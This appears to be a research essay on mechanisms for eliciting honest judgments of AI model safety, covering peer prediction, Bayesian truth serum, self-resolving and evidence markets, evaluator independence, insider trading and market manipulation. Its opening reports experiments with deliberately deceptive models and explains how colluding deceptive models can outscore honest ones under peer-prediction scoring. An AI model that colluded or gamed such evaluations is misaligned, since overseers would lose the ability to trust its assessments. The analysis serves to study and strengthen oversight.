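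Researchers trained a model to deceive, then retrained it using peer prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the scores came from a model with only 135 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

The method is less reliable than these results suggest. The honest version of a model scored higher than the deceptive version on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models the researchers used. Average scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Judging whether an answer is manipulative is probably more like judging answers in the humanities than in mathematics, so the good results may not carry over to safety behaviour.

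The researchers' honesty guarantee covers a single participant who lies while the others are honest. It originally required everyone to start from the same beliefs about how likely each answer is, but Qiu and colleagues prove an approximate version for a large and varied group whose beliefs differ. Neither version covers a group that lies together. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive models scored better. With a much smaller scorer, honest models still scored better when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

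*Agents-as-Peers* (2026) tested a simpler method, in which 12 models scored each other's answers. Average scores from other models correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Models' scores for their own answers correlated at only 0.54. This suggests that models don't share every human misconception, but they may have seen the questions in training. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) describes a system that rewards AI raters based on how their verdicts compare with each other's, then trains another model to follow the majority. If the raters shared a false belief, the system would teach it to that model.

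Using AI raters from different developers may not make their judgments more independent. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges from different companies are about as correlated as judges from the same company. The paper proposes giving less weight to agreement among judges that tend to make the same errors, but measuring those errors requires some trustworthy answers for comparison.

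### Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to pay for honesty without knowing in advance how common each answer should be. Everyone gives an answer and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. People then earn points for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted:

ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

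If 40% of people call a model unsafe, but people predicted on average that 25% would, everyone who said "unsafe" gets ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47 points. Everyone who said "safe" gets ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −0.22 points. People also lose points for inaccurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In one study that McCoy and Prelec describe, researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Those who agreed predicted that 61% of other students would agree, while those who refused predicted 30%. It is reasonable for someone to treat her own reaction as a sample of one, though doing so may look like a bias.

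The example with the two kinds of users shows why this rewards honesty. A user who saw bad conduct expects 34% of people to report it. She knows that those who saw only good conduct will predict 22%, so she expects the average prediction to be about 26%. She therefore thinks "bad" is likely to be more common than people predict, which makes reporting it her best choice even though she expects to be in the minority.

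The incentive gets weaker when everybody already knows how common each answer is, or when people give the same answer for different reasons. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) takes both situations from Prelec's paper. The second is likely with a word as vague as "unsafe", since one user may be worried about weapons and another about flattery, and they would then differ in how many people they think agree with them. A more specific question would help. The 2026 paper, which uses Bayesian truth serum to train models against sycophancy, notes that two different chains of reasoning can reach the same answer. The guarantee also requires a large enough group, and the organiser can't calculate how large without knowing people's starting beliefs.

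If everyone falsely believes that a model is safe and correctly predicts that everyone else will say so, the actual and predicted shares of "safe" answers are equal and everyone scores zero. The organiser saves money but can't tell this group from one that agrees because the model really is safe.

### The "surprisingly popular" rule

The same two questions can help an organiser choose an answer, whether or not anyone gets paid. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. If 40% call a model unsafe and people expected only 25% to, the rule selects "unsafe", even though 60% said "safe".

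This rule can correct a majority that is wrong for understandable reasons. In the earlier example, 70% of users had seen only good conduct from an unsafe model, so they voted "safe" and won. If all the users had also predicted the vote, they would on average have expected about 25% to say "unsafe". The actual share was 30%, higher than predicted, so the rule correctly picks "unsafe". But with 100 respondents, that share would typically vary by 4.6 points through chance, nearly as much as the 5-point gap the rule depends on. With 1,000 respondents, it would vary by about 1.4 points.

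Prelec and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the rule finds the best answer, while choosing the most popular or most confident answer can fail. Each kind of experience has to be more common when the matching answer is true, so users must see bad conduct more often from unsafe models than from safe ones. Respondents also have to reason correctly from what they have seen and share an understanding of how common each experience would be if the model were safe or unsafe. People who have used only one chatbot may have little idea how often an unsafe one misbehaves. With infinitely many respondents who meet these assumptions, and enough evidence available, the rule always gives the right answer.

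The rule has done well in experiments, but on subjects other than AI safety. MIT News reports tests on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by people's confidence. At that rate, if a majority got 20 questions in 100 wrong, the rule would get about 16 wrong. The tests measured how well the rule combines answers, so they don't show that paying people with Bayesian truth serum makes them more honest. They also didn't cover forecasts or market prices.

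Under this rule, a few well-informed people can overcome a widespread false belief. If 10% have found a serious flaw and everyone expects only 5% to answer "unsafe", the rule selects "unsafe". But a false rumour can produce the same result. If 10% of users have read an invented story about the model and the rest have never heard of it, "unsafe" will again be more popular than predicted. This violates the assumption that respondents share an understanding of who might have seen what, but the organiser would see the same numbers. If nobody has noticed a flaw, the rule can't reveal it.

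### Self-resolving markets

The market that Srinivasan and colleagues propose pays traders without ever checking the outcome. It works like this:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and gives her own probability.
2. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. Nobody knows in advance who will be last.
3. The last few traders get a flat fee.
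4. Everyone else gets paid for how much her forecast improved on the one before it, with the last forecast standing in for the truth.

If the previous forecast was *p*, hers was *q* and the last one was *r*, she earns

*r* ln(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

times a constant that sets the stakes. This is the payment from the logarithmic market scoring rule, with the last forecast in place of the outcome. If the constant is 100 and she moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, she gains about 17 units if the last forecast is 80% and loses about 17 if it is 40%.

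The last trader's forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because she has seen everyone else's forecasts and has some information of her own. But someone who forecasts just before her could profit by misleading her. The gap of a few traders, who get the flat fee, is meant to prevent this, because the information they add makes the effect of any one earlier forecast negligible.

The gap may have to be large. If each trader has a single piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula shows that a gap of 45 traders is enough to guarantee that a trader's expectation of the last forecast is within one percentage point of her own belief. If the evidence is right 90% of the time, 11 are enough. To score 45 traders with the weaker evidence, a market would have to attract about 90 and pay half of them a flat fee, and few questions about model safety attract that many people.

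Traders who all repeat the same forecast earn nothing here, because none of them improves on the one before. A shared false belief is more dangerous, because the honesty result assumes that traders' information is independent, given the truth. People who have all read the same flattering press coverage don't meet that condition. Suppose the forecast that a model is safe stands at 90% when a trader who has found a serious flaw moves it to 40%. If later traders ignore her and the market ends at 95%, she loses 68 units. In an ordinary market she would profit when the truth came out, but this market has no official result to correct her loss.

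Srinivasan and colleagues also suggest closing the market with trusted participants, which can reduce this risk. If they inspect the model carefully and ignore the crowd when it is wrong, earlier traders have a reason to predict what a careful inspection will find. The price then depends on the trusted participants' judgement, as it would with a panel.

Srinivasan and colleagues call for empirical tests but report none. The organisers of one market on scientific replications settled it on its own final prices because the replications took too long. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this is not evidence for self-resolving markets, since the traders had expected an ordinary one. The same survey warns that an ordinary market settled on its own price is a bubble, because no outside result anchors the price. The 2023 design's random ending and the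 gap before its last forecast reduce this risk, but the design still includes no examination of the AI model itself.

### Evidence markets

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, propose settling a market on evidence that the traders provide. In their running example, traders can bet on which of several language models is best at some task, such as refusing dangerous requests, and can also submit test questions with correct answers. When the market has collected a set number of questions, the organiser counts how many each model gets right.

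The model with the higher count doesn't automatically win. The organiser draws the winner by a weighted lottery. If model A gets a share *a* of the questions right and model B gets a share *b*, A wins with probability

e^(*a*/τ) ÷ (e^(*a*/τ) + e^(*b*/τ))

where τ, the "temperature", sets how random the lottery is. Suppose that of 100 questions, 60 support A, 40 support B and τ is 0.1. A's chance of winning is then 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻²), or 88%.

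The lottery limits what a trader can gain by hiding evidence. Suppose a trader who has bet on B withholds one question that supports A, and another question takes its place. If the new question also supports A, nothing changes. If it supports B, the count becomes 59 to 41 and A's chance falls to about 86%. If the replacement is equally likely to support either side, withholding the question lowers A's chance by about one percentage point on average. If the highest count always won, a single question could decide a close market.

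A price of 88% in this market means traders expect the lottery to choose A 88% of the time, not that A has an 88% chance of being safer. Someone who wants to know about the models should look at the questions. Hossain and colleagues note that the organiser can use the full count for any other purpose.

Traders also get paid for their questions. The market uses a logarithmic market scoring rule, but its liquidity parameter, *b*, falls as good evidence accumulates. Suppose the price is 50% and a trader submits a question that lowers *b* from 100 to 99. She gets 1 × ln 2, or 0.69 units, whichever model wins and even if she doesn't bet. At a price of 88% she would expect only 0.37 units, because new evidence is worth less when traders are already fairly sure. The sponsor can still lose at most 69 units, as in an ordinary market that starts with the same *b*. This limit includes the payments for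 evidence but not the cost of checking it.

Hossain and colleagues prove that honesty is approximately the best strategy, meaning that no trader can gain more than a small amount by withholding evidence or misreporting her belief. The organiser can make that amount as small as they like by raising the temperature. But the guarantee is weak for a market of the size in the example. With a starting parameter of 100, the proof limits what a trader with one question can gain by hiding it to 341 units, although the sponsor can't lose more than 69 in total. Lowering the limit to 1 unit would require either a temperature of about 4.7, at which A's chance of winning with 60 questions to 40 would be 51%, or a market with about 34,000 questions. The true gain from cheating is probably much smaller than the proven limit, but nobody has measured it.

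The result also assumes that traders care only about their expected profit in this market, already have their evidence without having to work or pay for it, and may hide questions but not invent bad ones. A developer with a model to sell doesn't fit the first assumption, and the second is unrealistic because good safety tests are hard to write.

One suggested way of scoring questions would work badly for safety. It divides the number of models that fail a question by the number that pass, so a question that four models fail and one passes earns 4 points. A question that every model fails earns nothing because it doesn't help rank them, but a dangerous request that no model refuses may be the most important safety finding.

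In principle, an evidence market handles a shared false belief better than the other mechanisms. Even if every trader starts out thinking A is safer, one who finds test questions that favour B can bet on B before submitting them. But traders won't submit questions about a problem that nobody suspects, such as a model's tendency to flatter its users.

The market also depends on an AI judge to reject questions that are wrong, irrelevant or duplicates. Hossain and colleagues considered using peer prediction for this, but rejected it because the people checking a question could also have money on the result. Under their plan, a trader who disagrees with the judge can stake money on a challenge and write a counter-argument. The same judge then decides again, and the trader loses her stake if the verdict doesn't change. Hossain and colleagues admit that the judge is a single point of failure.

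Adding more AI judges might not help much. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three AI models that had to decide whether a budget bill would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. All three found figures that implied cuts of about $825 billion, but wrongly answered no because no source explicitly confirmed that the bill had become law. They made the same mistake independently, so a majority vote couldn't correct it.

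Hossain and colleagues report no experiment or live test of an evidence market. They describe their system for checking evidence as a starting point that would need much more work before anyone used it with real money.

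## What raters, traders and formal evaluators are paid for

Proper scoring rules and peer prediction reward honesty only when people have no competing incentives. People who judge AI models usually do have them, such as finishing quickly, reaching the top of a ranking, or being invited back by the company whose model they are testing.

| Group | What raises its reward | Error this encourages | Evidence |
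|---|---|---|---|
| Contract raters paid per item | Rating faster | Careless or identical labels | The DICES researchers dropped 19 of 123 raters, some for suspicious speed |
| Unpaid users who vote | A pleasant answer | Approving flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 |
| Forecasters hoping for prizes or tokens | Finishing first, or answering more questions | Exaggerated or hasty forecasts | Mostly theory |
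| Traders | Knowing something before others do | Using secrets, or hiding them | A sacking and criminal charges in 2026 |
| Entrants in contests to find failures | Each new failure | Ignoring everything the model does well | Follows from the rules |
| Developers' own testers | A release that goes ahead on time | Generous readings of unclear results | Suggestive, including a disputed risk report |
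| Outside evaluators | The next fee or grant of access | Softened or missing criticism | Strong for pollution audits, thin for AI |
| Government institutes | Continued access and political support | Caution about offending either side | Very little |

### Raters, voters and prize-seekers

Suppose a contract rater earns 20 cents per output. She makes $6 an hour if she reads carefully, taking two minutes per output, and $24 an hour if she skims, taking 30 seconds. The organiser can discourage skimming by mixing in outputs whose correct labels are already known. If one output in ten is a check, and a skimmer gets 30% of the checks wrong, she has a 3% chance of being caught on each output she skims. Skimming saves her 90 seconds, worth 15 cents at the careful rate, so the penalty for a failed check has to be at least $5 to deter her. Careful raters who make an honest mistake would also lose that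 $5, which is the pay for 25 outputs. Offering further work to people with good records is probably fairer.

The checks also need to include plenty of unsafe outputs. If only 2% of the checked outputs are unsafe, a rater who labels everything "safe" gets 98% right.

Unpaid voters lose nothing by being careless. Their reward is the model's answer, which helps explain why OpenAI's users approved of a flattering model. They also choose whether to vote, so people who strongly like or dislike a model may vote more often than people who find it acceptable.

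Prizes can distort forecasts even when the organiser uses a proper scoring rule. Suppose 100 people all believe that a model has a 70% chance of passing a test, and the best forecast wins $1,000. If they all say 70%, they split the prize and get $10 each. If one of them says 71% instead, she wins alone if the model passes, so her expected prize is $700. Even saying 69% would give her an expected $300. The effect is weaker with many questions, but someone who is behind near the end of a contest still does best by taking a wild guess. Paying each forecaster according to her own score avoids this.

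If people earn tokens just for taking part, they also have an incentive to answer as many questions as possible or open several accounts. Recall Predict, a project that collected predictions about GPT-5, offered token rewards.

### Contests that pay for failures

Some contests pay people to find cases where a model does something it shouldn't. Entrants earn nothing for reporting good behaviour, so they look where they expect problems. This suits a developer who wants to fix those problems, and it finds rare harms much faster than checking random conversations.

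A contest that pays entrants for finding failures produces a list of weaknesses. Estimating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts, and those attempts have to represent some kind of use that people care about. If 300 entrants find 60 failures in 20,000 attempts, the resulting rate of 0.3% describes only what those entrants chose to try. Ordinary users might cause the same failures a thousand times less often. They might also run into a problem that no entrant looked for because the prize was too small.

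Failure counts from two contests are hard to compare because they depend on how many people searched for failures as well as on the model. Doubling the prize money would attract more entrants and probably lengthen the list of failures, even if the model stayed the same. A model with 60 known failures could be safer than a little-tested model with 20.

An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. Gray Swan estimated that attackers would succeed against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of scenarios when they had 15 attempts at each. If every attempt had the same independent chance, that would be about 0.6% per attempt and 45% over 100 attempts. These last two figures are only illustrations, because real attackers learn from their mistakes and scenarios differ in difficulty. Contest entrants with several weeks can make far more than 15 attempts.

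An organiser can estimate how many failures remain undiscovered if two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it also found about 30% of all failures, there are about 100 in total, of which the two teams have found 58. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. Contests that pay only the first person to report a failure make this estimate impossible, because nobody has a reason to report it again. Organisers could solve this by also paying a small amount for duplicate reports.

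### The Gujarat audit experiment

Pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence on what happens when evaluators depend on the firms they judge. Factories that could cause heavy pollution had to submit a yearly audit, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

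Under the old system, an auditor could lose its licence for filing a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors had presumably been skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

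- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading was within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. The plants in the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut the most, which makes sense because the regulator punished them hardest.

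Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped, but they also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without re-checks, for example, a plant could bribe its well-paid auditor. The 29% may not apply to every auditor in the state, because they mainly re-checked old-system auditors who also worked in the new system.

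Even infrequent re-checks can be a serious threat to auditors who falsify reports. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year. If it falsified all 15 reports and each plant had an independent 20% chance of a second visit, the team would have only about a 3.5% chance of avoiding any re-checks.

An AI version of this system would need an independent fund, an outside body to assign evaluators, and a second team to repeat some of the tests. The developer would have to keep the tested version of the model available so that the second team could use it with the same settings. Two AI evaluators could still honestly get different results because they wrote different prompts, whereas pollution auditors and re-checkers agreed on how to measure.

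### Developers' own testers

Developers' testers work for companies that lose money when a release is late. This can affect the result even if the testers are honest, because they could interpret unclear evidence generously or their employer could change the standard.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey about how people used Anthropic's model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to this kind of survey. The review shows why somebody outside the company should check the reasoning, although it doesn't show that the conclusion was false or that commercial pressure caused the mistakes.

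In 2023, Anthropic promised to define "ASL-4", the fourth level of its safety scale, by the time it had a model at level three. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with level-three protections without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy defined the capabilities that would require level four. According to Obsolete, the current policy still lacked the detailed warning tests that Anthropic had originally promised. Anthropic may have had good reasons to revise an early policy, but it also benefited from the revision.

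### How outside evaluators get access

METR avoids one of the conflicts of interest that affected auditors in Gujarat. Its *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluation work, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. A developer could still respond to criticism by withdrawing that access.

Companies usually attach conditions when they give evaluators access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR (2026) tested internal models and reviewed non-public evidence from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but none had editorial control over the public report.

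METR's criticism of Anthropic that month shows that an evaluator that depends on access can still disagree in public. Anthropic didn't cut METR off afterwards, and by October it was giving METR much more access. This is encouraging, but it is one case, and outsiders can't count the criticisms that evaluators withheld.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

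The negotiations were harder than the announcements suggested. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said that it removed only confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

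Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. They have three tiers, as described in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can make redactions, which the evaluator can publicly dispute | None |
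| Third | Roughly what an employee has | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to most of its internal systems, except customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator.

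Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The last condition seems hard to meet for people who work in its offices on its computers. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks but admits that the comparison is imperfect, and one difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator.

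METR's arrangement has some of what made the Gujarat system work, since Anthropic doesn't pay for a favourable answer. But Anthropic still picks its evaluators and decides how much each can see. There is also no sign that a second team will repeat a random sample of METR's work.

A developer can influence how readers understand a report even without the power to veto it. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which draws on Reuters, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public data. The researchers involved said the main findings stayed the same. Such changes matter more when a forecasting question is settled by someone's judgment of whether the report was favourable than when it is settled by a published number.

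The law still leaves these choices to developers. Anthropic supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, but in June 2026 Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. The Decoder reports that he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September provides for independent reviews but doesn't specify how they should work, according to RBC-Ukraine. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for independent reviews with broad access and for protection against retaliation by the companies.

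Government institutes don't need fees from developers either, but they may need the developers' cooperation. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the US AI Safety Institute got access to major new models from both companies through agreements in August 2024. An institute with such agreements might hesitate to embarrass a developer or its own government funder. The UK's AI Security Institute nevertheless published unflattering results about Astra.

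### Staff who know the result

Some staff at a developer or evaluator know a test result before it is published. If they trade on it, the market price may become more accurate. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* presents this as an advantage, because the public and policymakers could learn from markets what is happening inside AI companies. It suggests subsidising the most important markets. It also warns that dangerous information could leak, and that people may behave differently if they expect leaks.

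A play-money market on Manifold shows both sides of this. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the signatories. The Center wanted to keep the statement private until its press material was ready. On 20 May, a Manifold user who knew about the plan opened a market on whether another well-known statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month.

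Traders without inside information quickly pushed the price from 50% down to 10%. Then people who had seen or heard about the statement began to buy. The Center asked the market's creator to delete the market. Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, so the creator removed it from public listings and hid some comments, which made other users more suspicious. Insiders filled the comments with jokes, and some users concluded that the buying was a prank. A few insiders also agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying at a low price.

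The Center published the statement on 30 May. A forecast of 10% would have had a Brier score of 0.81, and one of 55% about 0.20, so the insiders made the price much more accurate. But some of them had known the release date for a week and deliberately kept the price far below what they believed. One experienced trader was 95% sure that insiders were trading and still put the chance of publication in May at only 55%. He bet against it and lost a sizeable amount of play money.

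Another trader, who had signed the statement, stayed up refreshing the web page and bought only when it became public. She moved the price from 59% to 92% about 25 minutes before the Center announced the statement on Twitter. She had inside information about when to look, but she didn't leak anything.

By 2026, people were making money from company secrets. OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired story quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company didn't say what the employee had bet on. Unusual Whales, a financial data firm, found 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts together bet $309,486 on the correct outcome. Nobody has proved that insiders placed these bets, and people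 can sometimes guess a launch date from public hints.

In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering over trades on Polymarket. Its statement, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on questions related to confidential Google data and made about $1.2 million. According to WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data* (2026), the questions were about which people would top Google's yearly search rankings, and he allegedly changed his bets as the internal data changed. Google said that the tool he used was available to all employees. If an AI developer put unpublished safety results on an internal page, its employees could trade on them in the same way.

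None of the known cases involved a safety test, but the legal argument would be similar. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that prosecutors rely on the principle that people can't trade for personal gain on important non-public information they got through a position of trust. The law is less clear about government secrets, because information without commercial value may not count as "property" under the wire fraud statute. This uncertainty could matter if somebody at a government institute traded on an unpublished test result.

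Insiders also make trading more expensive for everyone else. Suppose a contract is worth 50 cents on public information, 10% of traders already know the result, and the others buy and sell at random. If the answer is yes, 55% of trades will be purchases, and if it is no, 45% will be. Someone selling a contract should therefore ask for 55 cents, because the buyer might know the result, and someone buying should offer only 45 for the same reason. If 30% of traders know the result, these prices become 65 and 35 cents. Many ordinary traders will leave because of this gap, which increases the share of insiders and widens the gap further.

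An automated market maker keeps trading even with insiders, so the sponsor pays for their profits. In the logarithmic market with *b* = 100, an insider who knows that the answer is yes can move the price from 50% to 99% and earn about 68 of the 69 units that the sponsor can lose. An analyst who spent a day on research earns almost nothing if the insider trades first. Polls that offer no payment or prize are less vulnerable, because an insider's accurate forecast doesn't take money from anyone else.

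Exchanges catch some insiders. Pollard (2026) reports that Kalshi noticed "near-perfect" trades worth about $4,000 on markets about the YouTube star MrBeast. A video editor at his company had made them, and lost his job. Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, and investigators traced the Google engineer's payments. But this surveillance works best against people who win repeatedly, and a single bet on one system card would be much harder to spot.

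A safer rule is to close the market before the evaluator starts testing, when there is no result to leak. The evaluator would have to announce the starting date, and traders couldn't trade on anything they learned during the tests. A developer's own tests often run throughout training, so they may have no clear starting date.

### Manipulating votes and prices

Some people may care more about producing a misleading estimate than about winning money. A developer would like its model to look safe, and a competitor might want it to look unsafe.

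A fairly small number of fake votes can raise a model's place on a leaderboard. Suppose a model has 3,000 genuine votes and wins half of its comparisons against equally good models. About 150 fake wins would raise its win rate to 52.4% and its score by 17 points on the usual scale. When Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice in Chatbot Arena, the two entries' scores differed by about that much, and four other models ranked between them.

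Hiding the models' names and pairing the models at random makes cheating harder. If a site compares 100 models equally often, each one appears in 2% of comparisons, so a cheat would need about 7,500 comparisons to cast those 150 votes. He would also have to recognise the model's answers. Requiring verified accounts and limiting the votes from each one would help too. But nobody earns money by correcting a fake vote, so it stays in the average until the organiser finds it.

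Forecasting polls can use the median to limit how much one forecaster can shift the result. If one of 50 forecasters changes her answer from 30% to 100%, the mean rises by 1.4 percentage points, while the median moves no further than a neighbouring forecast. The median doesn't help much against someone who controls 20 accounts.

In a market, manipulation gives other traders a chance to profit. Suppose the true chance of an event is 30% and a manipulator pushes the price from there to 70%. With a logarithmic market maker, he should expect to lose about 0.34 × *b*, or about $2,070 if *b* is $6,100, enough to pay an analyst for a day's research. A trader who pushes the price back to 30% can expect to gain the same amount. The correction depends on somebody noticing the wrong price and having enough money to change it.

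Experiments have produced mixed results on how long manipulation lasts. The economist Colin Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and cancelled them before the races. The odds moved visibly, but the net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. In a laboratory market run by Robin Hanson and two colleagues, some traders had an incentive to push the price up. The other traders adjusted their offers, and prices remained as accurate as before.

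In a larger field experiment reported in 2025, the economists Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi randomly shifted prices in 817 prediction markets. The results were less reassuring, because the effects faded but were still visible after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. Markets on model safety have so few traders that they are probably relatively easy to manipulate. The Manifold market on the extinction statement jumped early on after bets worth about $3 each.

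The danger grows if someone makes decisions based on the price. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $100,000 less when the market price implies a low chance of a serious incident. The developer could then spend $2,070 to move the price and get the discount. The insurer could use the average price over 30 days instead. If other traders corrected the price every day, keeping it wrong for the whole month would cost about $62,000. If nobody corrected it, the developer would pay the $2,070 only once. Banning the developer and its staff from trading would help, as would publishing large positions, though people can trade through friends.

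Some traders can also cause the event they are betting on. The Los Angeles Times' *Betting on war?* describes how the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase ended a call with investors by reading out words that people had bet he would say. The company called this light-hearted and said it bars employees from betting on its confidential activities. To win a bet on AI safety, a tester could choose the less favourable of two defensible methods, or a developer's employee could delay a report until after the contract's deadline. At worst, someone could bet that an AI model will cause serious harm and then use the model to cause it.

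The organiser can limit how much a trader could earn by making an event happen. In a logarithmic market, that trader earns at most *b* ln(1 ÷ starting price) from the sponsor, or about $18,000 if *b* is $6,100 and the starting price is 5%. Cutting *b* to $610 would reduce the maximum to about $1,800, but would also make the price ten times cheaper to manipulate. For questions about serious harm, an unpaid poll may be better because no respondent profits from it when the harm occurs.

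## Measuring agreement with official results, and the record of scientific replication markets

A careless comparison with official results can make a useless crowd look skilled, so it is best to choose the method before any results come out.

### Scoring the crowd

The organiser has to decide when to read the price. In the Manifold market on the extinction statement, one trader's purchase after the statement was online improved the price's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.006, but the purchase took no foresight. A good rule is to use the average price over the last full day before the evaluator starts testing, and polls need the same cut-off. Averaging also limits the effect of one odd trade.

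The crowd's score then needs a naive rule to compare it with. Suppose ten models take a safety test, eight pass, and two crowds gave these chances of passing:

| | Crowd A | Crowd B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for each of the eight models that passed | 80% | 90% |
| Forecast for each of the two that failed | 80% | 60% |
| Share of results on the right side of 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.08 |

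Crowd A is 80% accurate and easily beats the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. But it can't tell one model from another, and is right so often only because 80% of the answers were yes. Crowd B has the same accuracy, although it saw that two of the models were riskier. The difference shows up when the naive rule is "always say 80%":

skill = 1 − (crowd's Brier score ÷ naive rule's Brier score)

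Crowd A's skill is 0 and Crowd B's is 0.5. The 80% pass rate should come from earlier tests, because nobody knows the current tests' pass rate in advance.

Another naive rule is that a new model will do better than the last one. This would have been right about OpenAI's simulated-workplace test of GPT-6 Astra but wrong about the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, where Astra attacked outside targets more often than its predecessor did.

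Questions about the same model are rarely independent, since one surprise in its training can make the crowd wrong about all of them. If *n* questions come in groups of *m*, and the crowd's errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about

*n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

separate questions. Twenty questions about four system cards, five on each, are worth only about seven if ρ is 0.5. Someone flipping a coin has a 23% chance of getting at least five out of seven right.

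Leaving out void questions can also make a crowd look more accurate than it was, especially if developers hold back bad results. Suppose a crowd was right on 12 of 16 settled questions and another four were void. Its accuracy was 75% on the settled questions, but could have been from 60% to 80% on all 20. The organiser should publish that range. In the AI Digest survey, one of the four questions about OpenAI's risk levels was void.

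### What agreement can show

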